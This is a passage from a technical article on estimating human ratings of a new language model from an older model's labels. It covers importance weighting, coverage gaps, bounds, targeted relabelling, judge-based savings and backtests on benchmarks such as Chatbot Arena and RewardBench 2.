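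Adding a linear predictor to such weights still gives a linear regression. Bruns-Smith and colleagues prove that each of its coefficients is

(1 − a) · predictor's coefficient + a · least-squares coefficient

where a is the share of the gap in that feature's average that the weights close. In the example, the least-squares slope is 0.5. If a penalised predictor has a slope of 0.3 and the weights close 80% of the gap, the combined slope is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46. The estimate is 0.695 + 0.46 × 0.155 = 0.766. With exact balance, a is 1 and the predictor drops out entirely.

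The result also holds with cross-fitting and for kernel methods, but not for predictors such as general neural networks. Bruns-Smith and colleagues warn that choosing the weights' penalty by cross-validation can set it to zero, which reduces the method to ordinary least squares. An evaluator who exactly balanced a 1,024-number embedding with 2,000 labels would in effect be fitting 1,024 coefficients to those labels.

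Weighting can therefore involve extrapolation that is easy to miss. If the successor wrote only document-citing answers, its average score from the judge would be 0.90, higher than that of any old answer. Linear weights would still match this average by giving long answers 117% of the total weight and short ones −17%, for an estimate of 0.825. Because short answers would have negative weight, each accepted one would lower the estimate. Requiring non-negative weights prevents this, and Bruns-Smith and colleagues list limited extrapolation as one advantage of that constraint.

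But non-negative weights limit extrapolation only for the average. In the original example, the weights that match 0.795 are all positive and average 1, yet using them still assumes that the line continues beyond the old answers for a tenth of the successor's outputs. Those outputs score 0.90, and no old output does, so no weighting can reproduce their share. Comparing the share of outputs in each range of the judge's score would reveal the mismatch.

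## Outputs that no old label covers

Weighting, transport and balancing only redistribute existing labels, so none of them can supply the missing ratings for outputs like the document-citing answers in the worked example. An evaluator has to find the outputs that no old label covers, then decide whether to leave them out of the score, put bounds on their ratings, or pay people to rate some of them.

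### Impossible outputs and rare ones

The labelled set can lack a kind of output because the old model could not produce it or produced it too rarely. The old system in the example had no retrieval tool, so it could never cite retrieved documents. If it had used such a tool in only one answer out of 10,000, a set of 2,000 labels would probably still contain no such answers and have a mean weight of 0.9.

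In Xiang and colleagues' simulation of vanishing corrections, the mean weight at the middle shift was at most 0.177 in 95% of samples, even though support was complete. A low mean weight therefore shows that labels are missing, but not that the old model could not produce the outputs.

If none of n labelled outputs has a certain feature, the 95% upper limit on the share of the old model's outputs with that feature is about 3/n. With 2,000 labels, the limit is 0.0015. If 10% of the new model's answers cite documents and none of the labelled ones do, each document-citing answer would have a weight of at least 0.10 / 0.0015, or 67. If the evaluator generates another 100,000 responses from the old model and none cites documents, the limit falls to 0.00003.

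The system's records are often more informative than the sample. A new tool, a new language, a higher length limit or a looser refusal policy can each let the successor produce outputs that the old system could not.

Labelling more of the old model's answers would never cover a kind of answer that the old model cannot write. If the old model writes a kind of answer once in 10,000 times, the evaluator would need about 500,000 old answers to find 50 examples. In both cases, it is easier to label 50 of the successor's own answers.

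### Finding them with weights and classifiers

The mean weight measures the size of the gap but doesn't show which outputs are in it. Its standard error in the worked example is about 0.02, so it would not reliably reveal a gap of less than 4% of the successor's output.

To find the outputs themselves, the evaluator can apply the classifier to the successor's responses, again with cross-fitting, and look for those that it assigns to the successor almost surely. If a group of outputs makes up a share q_G of the successor's output and has weight w_G, the labelled set should contain about n · q_G / w_G of them. For a group that makes up a tenth of the successor's output, with 2,000 labels and 10,000 unrated responses, the numbers are:

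| Classifier's probability | Weight | Old labels expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 2,000 | 0.1 |

A reasonable rule is to treat a group as uncovered if it is expected to have fewer than about ten labels. The evaluator should choose this threshold before seeing any estimates.

Habitual phrases can identify a model even if they don't affect people's ratings, so a response can get a high probability even when the old labels include useful ones for it. The evaluator should therefore read some of the flagged responses. If they stand out only because of such phrases, a representation that omits the phrases will bring the responses back into the part that old labels cover. But if they stand out because they cite documents, useful labels are missing.

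### What distance ratios show

Nearest-neighbour distances offer a check that needs neither weights nor a classifier. For each of the successor's outputs, the evaluator divides the distance to the nearest old output by the distance to the nearest other successor output. A ratio near 1 suggests that old outputs surround the new one about as closely as new outputs do. Xiang and colleagues computed these averages for their tests on models that people had already rated:

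| Successor's outputs | Distance to nearest old output | Distance to nearest successor output | Ratio | Share with ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Chatbot Arena | 0.855 | 0.871 | 0.98 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Chatbot Arena | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | 0.955 | 0.163 | 5.85 | 94.2% |
| Claude and people, RewardBench 2 | 0.936 | 0.164 | 5.71 | 94.1% |

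They interpret the Chatbot Arena ratios as support for their overlap assumption. They interpret the RewardBench 2 ratios as a sign of weaker overlap, which is consistent with their larger errors on that benchmark. Both interpretations are open to doubt.

On Chatbot Arena, the old outputs came from Koala-13B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Even so, GPT-4's outputs were slightly closer to their nearest Koala-13B output than to their nearest GPT-4 output, with a distance ratio of 0.98. This may be because there were 1,615 old votes and only 998 for GPT-4, and a larger set tends to contain a closer neighbour. With an intrinsic dimension of 24, nearest-neighbour distances shrink roughly as n^(−1/24), so two samples of these sizes from the same distribution would have a ratio of about (998 / 1,615)^(1/24), which is also 0.98. The distances are therefore no evidence that GPT-4 and Koala-13B write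 differently.

One explanation is that the embedding mostly reflects the prompts. Each vote in this test has two embedded prompt-response pairs, and both contain the prompt, so votes on similar questions could be close together even if the answers are very different. If so, the ratio shows that the old prompts cover the new ones, but it is very weak evidence that the old responses cover the new ones.

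Claude's ratio of 5.85 on RewardBench 2 is high mainly because the distance to the nearest successor output was less than a fifth of that on Chatbot Arena. The distance to the nearest old output was only about a tenth larger. Repeated responses are a likely cause of the small successor distance. Xiang and colleagues compared candidate responses with those of a pool of opponents, so the same Claude response may appear in several comparisons. Half of the joint embedding would then be identical across those comparisons, and the other half would describe answers to the same prompt. If the successor distance had been 0.871, as on Chatbot Arena, the ratio would have been 1.10. The ratio of 5.85 is therefore weak evidence of poor overlap on RewardBench 2, although overlap may still have been poor.

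An evaluator can make the ratio more informative by excluding neighbours that share a prompt and by using equal numbers of old and new outputs. It is better to look at the ratios of individual outputs, because the average can hide a gap. If the ratio were 1 for nine-tenths of the successor's answers and 3 for the other tenth, which cite documents, the average would be 1.2.

The evaluator can test whether the embedding detects gaps by deleting a known kind of output from the old set. For example, if the evaluator removes all the old answers that contain computer code and recomputes the ratios, they should rise for the successor's answers with code. If they don't, a ratio near 1 is no evidence that the old labels cover the successor's other answers.

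### How coverage limits precision

Even when the old model wrote some outputs of every kind, it may have written too few of the successor's typical ones. Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error of a weighted estimate in this situation. Let T be a set of outputs that makes up a share α of the successor's output and β of the old model's. If the labels for any given output in T have a standard deviation of at least σ, the standard error is at least

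σ · α / √(β · n) · √(1 + χ²)

χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two models' distributions within T. The last part, a mismatch factor, equals 1 if both models write the outputs in T in the same proportions.

The formula follows from the variance of a weighted mean. About β · n labels fall in T, and their average weight is α / β. The mean of their squared weights is (α / β)² · (1 + χ²). Multiplying this by σ² and by the share β, then dividing by n, gives the smallest possible variance.

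In the worked example, let T be the long answers, so α is 0.7 and β is 0.3. The mismatch factor is 1 because the weights depend only on the kind of answer. Acceptance among long answers has a standard deviation of 0.4. The limit is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 / √600 = 0.0114, which is nearly all of the 0.0117 that remains when a judge predicts the acceptance rate of each kind perfectly.

With weights on the full text, σ measures only how much raters disagree about a single output, which is less than the overall spread of the labels. The formula uses the smallest such disagreement in T. If T includes one common response that every rater would accept, σ is zero and the formula puts no lower limit on the standard error, which may still be large.

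To apply the limit, Landesberg and Narayan define T by how predictable a response is under the successor. They compute each response's negative log-probability per token under the successor and include in T every response that scores at or below the 90th percentile for the successor's own outputs, so α is 0.9. The share of old responses in T, called the target-typicality coverage, estimates β. They advise against relying on reweighted labels alone if this coverage is below 0.7.

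For 2,000 labels, with σ = 0.4 and a mismatch factor of 1, the limits are:

| Coverage β | Labels in T | Lowest standard error | Half-width of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,800 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 0.70 | 1,400 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 0.19 | 380 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.080 | 0.158 |

The lowest coverage that Landesberg and Narayan found in their benchmark was 0.19. Coverage that low roughly doubles the standard error compared with full coverage, but the estimate would still be usable. At a coverage of 0.01, the estimate would be too imprecise to distinguish a model whose outputs people accept 70% of the time from one whose outputs they accept 80%.

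Mismatch within T probably increased the standard error more than low coverage did in their benchmark. They report that the two together multiplied the standard error by about 24 for the system with a coverage of 0.19, and by about 61 for another with 0.49. Low coverage alone would have multiplied it by only 2.1 and 1.3. An evaluator who checked coverage but not the variation of the weights would have wrongly expected the larger increase for the first system.

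The threshold of 0.7 also needs care because Landesberg and Narayan chose it for detecting differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 responses, which puts about 3,500 labels in T. An evaluator with 2,000 labels can't have that many in T even with full coverage. Measured coverage can also be inaccurate. Their benchmark included a copy of the logged model, for which coverage should be 0.9 by construction, but they measured 0.796. Errors in the log-probabilities could therefore make a usable set of labels fall below the threshold.

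High coverage doesn't rule out missing kinds of output. The successor might assign high probability to every old answer, making the coverage 1, while a tenth of its own answers cite documents and have no labels. Computing coverage also requires the successor's log-probabilities for text that another model wrote. Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer these for their chat models, and that only one company hosting open models provided them reliably.

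### Scoring only the covered part

The simplest remedy is to report a score for only the outputs that the old labels cover. In the worked example, this is the self-normalised score of 0.767. It doesn't estimate the new model's overall rating, because it leaves out 10% of the model's answers. Users will receive those answers too, and they may be the main reason the developer released the model.

Covered scores are also hard to compare across models. If another successor cites documents in 40% of its answers, its covered score describes only the other 60%. Each model would then be scored on a different subset of its answers, which would leave out its newest behavior.

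### Bounds on the full score

An evaluator who wants a score for all the successor's outputs can calculate how much the ones that no old label covers could change it. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, by Tang and Wiens, gives a general formula for this error. The plain weighted estimate is too low by the new policy's probability of taking unsupported actions (here, giving answers that no old label covers), multiplied by the average reward of those actions. If 10% of the successor's answers cite documents and people would accept 60% of those, the estimate of 0.69 is too low by 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06.

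The acceptance rate must lie between 0 and 1, so these answers add between 0 and 0.10, and the full score is between 0.69 and 0.79. The width of this interval is the uncovered share times the range of the labels, and more old labels can't reduce it. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors, with a standard error of 0.0117, gives 0.667–0.813.

Such bounds can show which model is better even when they look wide. The old model scored 0.695, so the successor is better if people accept more than 5% of its document-citing answers. Allowing for sampling error in the old labels, the acceptance rate must be above about 23% for the evaluator to be confident that the successor is better. Many evaluators would be willing to assume a rate that high after reading a few of the answers.

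Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) assume that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases, so an unrated output must have an average label close to those of its rated neighbours. They then find the highest and lowest contributions the unsupported region could make within this limit.

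Suppose the document-citing answers are 0.5 units from the old model's long answers and 1 unit from its short ones. People accepted 80% of the long answers, so the acceptance rate for document-citing answers can differ from 0.80 by at most 0.5 · L. People accepted 65% of the short answers, so the rate must also be within L of 0.65.

| Limit L | Possible acceptance of document-citing answers | Bounds on the full score |
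|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65–0.95 | 0.755–0.785 |
| 0.4 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.750–0.790 |
| 0.6 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.740–0.790 |
| 1.6 or more | 0–1.00 | 0.690–0.790 |

The true score of 0.75 lies outside the bounds for L = 0.3. An evaluator could easily choose L = 0.3, because it is the smallest value consistent with the old labels if short and long answers are 0.5 units apart. The labels can show that L is too small for the outputs people have rated, but not how quickly acceptance changes among outputs unlike those. It is therefore safer to report bounds for several values of L, or the value of L at which the conclusion would change.

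Transport relies on smoothness too, but its single estimate of 0.775 gives no sign of how much depends on the assumption.

### Buying labels where they are missing

Bounds require no new data, but a few new ratings are usually much more informative. Suppose the evaluator draws 50 of the successor's document-citing answers at random and people accept 30 of them. The estimate becomes 0.69 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.75.

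The old labels contribute a variance of 0.2² × 0.2275 / 1,400 for short answers and 0.7² × 0.16 / 600 for long ones, which is 0.000137 in total. The new labels add 0.1² × 0.24 / 50 = 0.000048. The standard error is the square root of the sum, or about 0.014.

To get the same precision from new ratings alone, the evaluator would have to sample at random from all the successor's answers. At an acceptance rate of 0.75, each label has a variance of 0.1875. Dividing this by the target variance of 0.000185 gives about 1,000 labels, twenty times as many.

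Part of this advantage comes from the old labels and part from choosing where to add new ones. If the evaluator combined the old labels with new labels on randomly chosen outputs, about 300 new labels would be enough. Targeting the new labels reduces that number to 50.

The new labels must be weighted by the share of the successor's output they represent. In the self-normalised estimate, the old labels have a total weight of 1,800 and represent 90% of that output, so the 50 new labels need a total weight of 200, or 4 each. Giving them a weight of 1 each would produce an estimate of 0.762 instead of 0.75. Tang and Wiens demonstrate the same mistake with two equally common situations, one that always earns a reward of 1 and one that always earns 0. Every policy therefore scores 0.5. Adding one correct annotation for the situation that earns 1 makes it appear twice as often as the other, which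 raises the estimate to 2/3.

One solution keeps each logged record's total weight at 1 and divides it between the observed outcome and any annotations attached to that record. It then computes the density ratio as if the old policy had also produced the annotated actions. The estimate is unbiased if the annotations are right on average and each action the new policy can take appears in either the log or the annotations. Pooling labels from several older models, with the mixture of their policies as the ratio's denominator, also works because no single old policy has to cover every action.

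Tang and Wiens had medicine in mind, where a doctor can only guess what would have happened under a different treatment. In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove that even when these guesses are biased, a doubly robust estimate remains unbiased if the analyst uses them only to train the outcome model, and not in the weighted correction. But this result requires the original data to cover every action that the new policy can take.

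It therefore offers no protection for the document-citing answers. If annotators overrate these answers by 0.10, the final estimate will be 0.01 too high even if the annotations enter only through the predictor. An evaluator of language models can avoid guessing, because the successor's answer exists and a person can rate it under the same rubric as the old ones.

### When 50 labels are not enough

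The calculation depends on the size of the gap. This table keeps the acceptance rates at 0.767 for covered answers and 0.60 for uncovered ones, and changes only the uncovered share:

| Uncovered share | Standard error with 50 targeted labels | Random new labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.014 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 0.023 | 390 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 175 |

The number of new labels needed doesn't depend on how many kinds of output the old labels miss. If they miss a tenth of the new model's outputs, labeling 50 outputs drawn at random from that tenth would give about the same precision whether it contained one kind or twenty. The evaluator needs a reliable way to tell whether an output is covered, but doesn't have to name every kind that isn't.

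The old labels must also still be right for the covered part. Suppose they overstate the current acceptance rate for those answers by 0.06, because raters have become stricter or because the successor's long answers are worse than the old model's. This adds an error of 0.054 to the score, nearly four times the standard error of 0.014. About 70 random new labels alone would then give as accurate an estimate as the 2,000 old labels and the 50 targeted ones combined.

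### Splitting a budget

With more money, the evaluator has to decide when to stop labelling the uncovered answers. Let q_k be the successor's share of kind k, σ_k the standard deviation of its labels, n_k the number of old labels and m_k the number of new ones. The variance of the estimate is

Σ q_k² · σ_k² / (n_k + m_k)

If every label costs the same, the next one should go to the kind with the largest value of q_k · σ_k / (n_k + m_k). This is Neyman allocation, a standard rule for stratified surveys, adjusted for existing labels.

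In the worked example, q_k · σ_k is 0.049 for document-citing answers, 0.28 for long ones and 0.095 for short ones. The first 105 or so new labels should all go to document-citing answers. After that, about 85% should go to long answers and 15% to document-citing ones. Short answers need no new labels until long answers have about 4,100.

The evaluator won't know σ_k for a kind that nobody has rated. For acceptable-or-unacceptable labels, σ_k can't exceed 0.5, so 0.5 is a safe starting value. The rule assumes that the old labels are still valid. An evaluator who doubts this should spend some of the budget on covered answers, even though the formula assigns them none.

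Judges' scores cost money too. Landesberg and Narayan describe a square-root law for dividing a budget between human labels and automatic scores. If labels contribute A / m to the variance and scores contribute B / M, the cheapest mix satisfies

m / M = √[(A / B) · (cost of a score / cost of a label)]

When A and B are equal and a label costs 16 times as much as a score, the evaluator should buy one label for every four scores. At the best mix, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. If labels cause 90% of the variance but take up only half the budget, the evaluator should buy more labels.

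### How much a judge can save

A judge could also reduce the number of new labels needed, but usually not by much when the new model is as good as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study an evaluator who has some human labels for a model and any number of a judge's verdicts on the same model. Both are yes-or-no. They prove that no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

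1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the label and the verdict. The result covers methods that treat the scores as a black box, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.

They then consider a judge that agrees with the correct labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. If that agreement is at least 50%, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. They argue that this case arises when evaluating the newest models on tasks about as hard to judge as to perform. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

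A judge that usually agrees with people may still save few human labels. Suppose people accept 90% of a model's answers, and the judge accepts 95% of those and rejects 40% of the others. The judge agrees with people 89.5% of the time, but ρ², the squared correlation between their verdicts, is only 0.14, so using the judge saves about 14% of the labels. Most of the agreement comes from answers that nearly everyone would accept.

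The limit of two doesn't always apply to the document-citing answers, because people accept only 60% of them and a judge may well agree with people more often than that. The general formula still applies, and it gives a ρ² of 0.35 for a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the accepted answers and 80% of the rejected ones. With that judge, 50 labels give the same precision as 77 without it. The standard error for the whole score would fall only from 0.0136 to 0.0130, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the old labels. For 50 labels to give the same precision as 100, the judge would have to be right about 86% of the time.

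The same quantity determines the saving when an evaluator compares two systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) have people and an automatic metric score both systems on the same inputs. If there are many more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones, the share of human labels that the metric saves is about the squared correlation between the human score differences and the metric's. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves about 36%. Because the correlation is squared, a metric that tends to disagree with people can also be useful.

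An evaluator can estimate this correlation from a first batch of labels before deciding how many more to buy, but the estimate is rough if the batch is small. If the correlation in a batch of 50 labels is 0.6, the true saving could plausibly be from about 15% to 57%.

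## Testing the procedure on models already rated

The checks described so far need no ratings of the successor, but they can't show how far the estimate is from the score human raters would give. Measuring that error requires a model whose human score is already known. A developer that has rated several generations of models can treat one of them as new, hide its labels, and see how closely the procedure recovers its score.

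### Running the test

1. Choose two models that people have rated under the same rubric. Treat the earlier one as the old model and the later one as the successor.
2. Hide the later model's labels from everyone who works on the estimate. Use the same n and N as in the real task, dropping data if necessary.
3. Write down the representation, the classifier's settings, any cap on the weights, and the predictor.
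4. Run every step, including the checks that need no labels, and record the estimate and its interval.
5. Reveal the labels, then record the error and whether the interval contains the later model's score.

Only a test that uses the old model's labels to estimate the successor's score resembles the real task. In the worked example, the reverse test would be easier, with full overlap and no weight above 3.5.

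If people rated both models in the same campaign, the test measures errors from the weights and the predictor but not from changes in raters' standards. If they rated the models in separate campaigns a year apart, the test also includes errors from changing standards. An evaluator who has both kinds of pair of models can compare the errors to see how much changing standards contribute.

The judge must not have trained on the hidden labels. Public ratings such as Chatbot Arena votes may be in a language model's training data. If the judge trained on them, the direct estimate would look more accurate than it will be for an unreleased model.

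The hidden labels also give only an estimate of the later model's score. At an acceptance rate of 0.75, their average has a standard error of 0.0097 with 2,000 labels and 0.031 with 200. With 200, most of the apparent error could therefore come from the hidden labels. Over many pairs, the evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the variance of the hidden labels' average from the mean squared error. Landesberg and Narayan make the same kind of correction.

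### Comparing it with simpler methods

An error of 0.03 is hard to interpret without knowing the error of an easier method. Three comparisons are easy to add: reusing the old model's score, using the direct estimate alone, and drawing a small random sample of the hidden labels to simulate paying for new ratings.

The last comparison gives a common unit. If labels for the later model have variance s², an average of m fresh labels has a mean squared error of s²/m. An estimate with a given bias and standard error is therefore worth

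m = s² / (bias² + standard error²)

fresh labels. In the worked example, the true score is 0.75 and s² is 0.1875:

| Estimate | Value | Bias | Standard error | Worth in fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score carried over | 0.695 | −0.055 | 0.010 | 60 |
| Direct | 0.795 | +0.045 | 0.001 | 90 |
| Doubly robust | 0.780 | +0.030 | 0.012 | 180 |
| Self-normalised | 0.767 | +0.017 | 0.013 | 400 |
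| Old labels plus 50 targeted ones | 0.750 | 0 | 0.014 | 1,000 |

The self-normalised estimate is closer to the true score than the doubly robust one here only by luck. It assumes that people accept 77% of document-citing answers, which is closer to the true 60% than the 90% the judge predicts. If people accepted 90% of them, the true score would be 0.78 and the doubly robust estimate would be exactly right. The evaluator therefore can't choose between methods from one pair.

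### Placing a new successor on the scale

The test is most useful when the evaluator repeats it on pairs that range from near-copies to very different models. For each pair, the evaluator records how far apart the models are, using measures that don't need the later model's labels, such as the uncovered share, the effective sample size (ESS) and the classifier's accuracy on held-out outputs. The sets of outputs should be the same size for every pair, because a classifier usually becomes more accurate with more training data. The evaluator can then compute the same measures for the real successor and look at the errors for pairs with similar values.

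Suppose six past pairs resemble the worked example, and their doubly robust estimates had errors of +0.01, −0.02, +0.03, 0, +0.04 and −0.02. The root-mean-square error is 0.024. Sampling alone would give 0.015, from standard errors of 0.0119 for the estimate and 0.0097 for the hidden labels. The error not explained by sampling is √(0.024² − 0.015²), or about 0.018.

Adding this to the estimate's own standard error gives 0.022, which widens the interval for the successor from 0.757–0.803 to 0.737–0.823. The wider interval contains the true score of 0.75, which the original one missed. However, six errors give only a rough idea of the typical error, and the true root-mean-square error could plausibly be from 0.015 to 0.05.

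A simpler rule uses the largest past error as the margin. If the new pair is like a random draw from the same population as k past pairs, its error exceeds all of theirs with probability 1/(k + 1). The largest error here is 0.04, so 0.74–0.82 is roughly an 86% interval. A 95% interval would need 19 past pairs.

Pairs that share a model provide less evidence than separate ones. Eight rated models form 28 forward pairs but supply only eight sets of labels, so one unusual set affects seven pairs. The successor may also differ from the old model more than the models in any past pair differ from each other, or have an ability that no earlier model gained. In either case, past errors are a poor guide to the error for the successor, and the evaluator needs fresh labels.

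### What to report with an estimate

The report should say who rated the old outputs, when, and under which rubric, which prompts the score covers, and whether the successor trained on the labels. It should also describe the representation and how the evaluator chose it. The numbers for the worked example would be:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Old model's score | 0.695 |
| Direct estimate | 0.795 |
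| Self-normalised estimate | 0.767 |
| Doubly robust estimate, with its sampling interval | 0.780 (0.757–0.803) |
| Labels, and ESS by Kish's formula | 2,000 and 958 |
| Share of the successor's output with no old labels | 10% |
| Score if people rejected or accepted all of that share | 0.690 or 0.790 |
| Root-mean-square error on similar past pairs | 0.024 over six pairs |
| Interval that allows for past errors | 0.737–0.823 |
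| Estimate after 50 targeted fresh labels | 0.750, standard error 0.014 |

Listing the estimates together lets readers see which conclusions depend on the method. Every estimate except the lower limit of 0.690 is above the old model's rating, but the estimated improvement is either 0.055 or 0.10, depending on the method.

### An early test on dialogue systems

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) tested ENIGMA, a method that estimates how people would score a dialogue system from their conversations with other systems. This is harder than reweighting single responses because what a person says next depends on the system's last reply. There are therefore no conversations between people and the new system to compare with the old ones.

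ENIGMA has the new system write a reply at every turn of the old conversations. Let s be a conversation so far, a the old system's reply, s′ the conversation after the person answers, and a′ the new system's reply at that point. The method looks for weights ζ such that, for any function ν,

Σ ζ(s, a) · ν(s′, a′) = Σ ζ(s, a) · ν(s, a)

where the sums run over all turns. If the weights are right, moving every weighted conversation forward by one turn leaves the overall mix of situations unchanged. For this to hold, Jiang and colleagues pad all conversations to the same length and link the end of each to the start of another. One neural network proposes weights while another looks for a function that violates the equation. The final score is self-normalised, and without that step the estimates in their test failed to approach the true scores.

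The first dataset contained 24 systems that sold airline tickets. Twenty people talked to each system five times, for a total of 2,400 conversations. The researchers estimated each system's score from conversations with the other 23. Averaged over three measures of success, the correlation between the estimates and the actual scores was 0.96. Self-play, in which a simulated customer talks to the system, had a correlation of 0.73. Among systems that performed reasonably well, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.37.

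These scores seem to measure whether the system made the right booking more than what people thought of it, because the software displayed task-completion scores at the end. Participants could also choose from ready-made replies, which made their behaviour more predictable. The second dataset, in which people rated 29 chat systems on ten aspects of quality, is closer to an evaluator's problem. The table shows correlations averaged across those aspects.

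| Conversations used | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| All from the other 28 systems | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| A random half | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| A random tenth | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Excluding systems similar to the target | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Removing similar systems hurt the results about as much as removing 90% of the data. Jiang and colleagues argue that no method can work when the systems are too different, and they chose to collect conversations from systems like the ones they wanted to evaluate. The high correlations are therefore evidence about how the method performs when the old and new systems are similar.

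The correlations show that the weights were informative. Using the average score of the other 23 ticket-selling systems as the estimate would have given a correlation of exactly −1, because the higher a system's score, the lower the average of the rest. But a constant error, such as every estimate being 0.1 too high, would not change the correlation, so an evaluator who needs the score itself should measure the error directly.

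### A test with ranked responses

Bhargava and colleagues tested several ways to estimate how often a model's first response would be people's favourite. Their best weighted estimate, which weights each unordered set S of responses, is

(1/n) Σ [ν(S) / ν₀(S)] · π(favourite, given S)

Here ν and ν₀ are the probabilities that the new and old models produce the set of responses, and π is the probability that the new model would put people's favourite first. If the set has two responses and the new model is twice as likely to write the favourite as the other, π is 2/3. The estimate uses π instead of checking whether the favourite came first, which removes some random variation.

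The first test used a simulated problem with seven possible responses to each prompt. When the predictor of people's preferences had the correct form, the doubly robust version of the set-based estimate had the lowest error. Adding noise to the features that determined preferences made the direct estimate worse than the weighted ones, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy.

They then took 500 prompts from a public dataset called Nectar, each with seven responses from popular language models. Two small models, Phi3 and Llama3, assigned probabilities to these responses but did not write any. Phi3 served as the old model, and the new model was a mixture of the two that shifted gradually from Phi3 to Llama3. Ordinary weighting had the highest error at every list length, and set-based weighting had the lowest for lists of more than two responses.

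This test is much easier than evaluating free text, because both models chose from the same seven responses, which guaranteed overlap. When the list contains all seven, both models always produce the same set, so every set-based weight is 1. Nectar also comes from a project on learning from AI feedback, so the rankings probably come from a model rather than people.

With lists of two, the direct estimate did well because most of the true values were close to 0.5. A constant guess of 0.5 was already accurate, and the weights only added noise. Testing on pairs of models with similar scores can make almost any stable estimate look good, so the comparison should include carrying over the old score.

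### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan ran a larger test on 4,961 English prompts from Chatbot Arena. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. The four others were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, served as the truth. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

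The test covered 13 estimators, with sample sizes from 500 to about 5,000 and GPT-5 scores for 5% to 100% of the sample. Each combination ran 50 times, for 16,250 runs. Most estimators first used the GPT-5 scores to fit a rising curve that converts the judge's scores to GPT-5's scale. Some also accounted for response length.

The results for seven of the estimators, averaged over all settings, were:

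| Estimator | Pairs in the right order | Root-mean-square error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw average | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Direct, calibrated judge | 91.8% | 0.022 | 85.0% |
| Direct, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 | 86.1% |
| Raw weights, self-normalised | 38.3% | 0.160 | 98.3% |
| Stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 | 99.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 | 99.2% |
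| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, with length | 94.1% | 0.026 | 99.3% |

The errors and intervals exclude the unhelpful system, but the ordering includes it. The judge's raw scores already put most pairs in the right order, so calibration mainly corrected the level of the scores. Refitting the calibration curve in each bootstrap sample, with a correction for bias, raised the coverage of the direct estimate's intervals to about 95%.

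Stabilised weights put pairs in the right order no more often than chance would, but their error was almost as small as the direct estimate's.

### Why the weighted estimates failed

Landesberg and Narayan give two reasons, which they say they can't separate. One is that the token probabilities were unreliable, even for the copy. They suggest causes such as rounding and randomness in the company's interface. The other is poor coverage, which limits the precision of any correctly weighted estimate.

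Noisy probabilities and poor coverage explain why the raw weights failed, but not why the stabilised weights had a small error, since both problems should make estimates scatter widely. The method of stabilisation supports the earlier suggestion that nearly constant weights kept the estimates close to the old model's score.

Stabilisation replaces the raw weights with two versions, one that rises with the judge's score and one that falls. It then mixes these versions, and optionally a constant weight of 1, in the proportions that minimise the variance of the result. This criterion doesn't penalise bias, so it favours flat weights. An optional cap limits the variance of the weights to 1, which keeps the ESS at 50% or more.

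The reported ESS limits how far such weights can move an estimate. When the weights average 1, the weighted mean differs from the unweighted mean by the covariance of weight and score, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weights is √(n/ESS − 1). Landesberg and Narayan put the ordinary systems' average scores near 0.75, and scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75 have a standard deviation of at most 0.433.

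| System | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | Standard deviation of stabilised weights | Largest possible change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The unhelpful system's corrected score was about 0.48, or 0.27 below the others. Stabilised weights could lower the estimate by at most 0.18, so they could not have produced the right answer. The real limit was probably much lower, because the 0.18 figure assumes that every score is 0 or 1. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest possible change would be 0.09.

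The same inequality gives a general check. If the successor's score differs from the old model's by Δ and the old scores have standard deviation σ, then correct weights under full overlap must satisfy

ESS / n ≤ 1 / (1 + (Δ/σ)²)

For Δ = 0.27 and σ = 0.2, the ESS can be at most 35% of the sample. A higher value would mean the weights are wrong.

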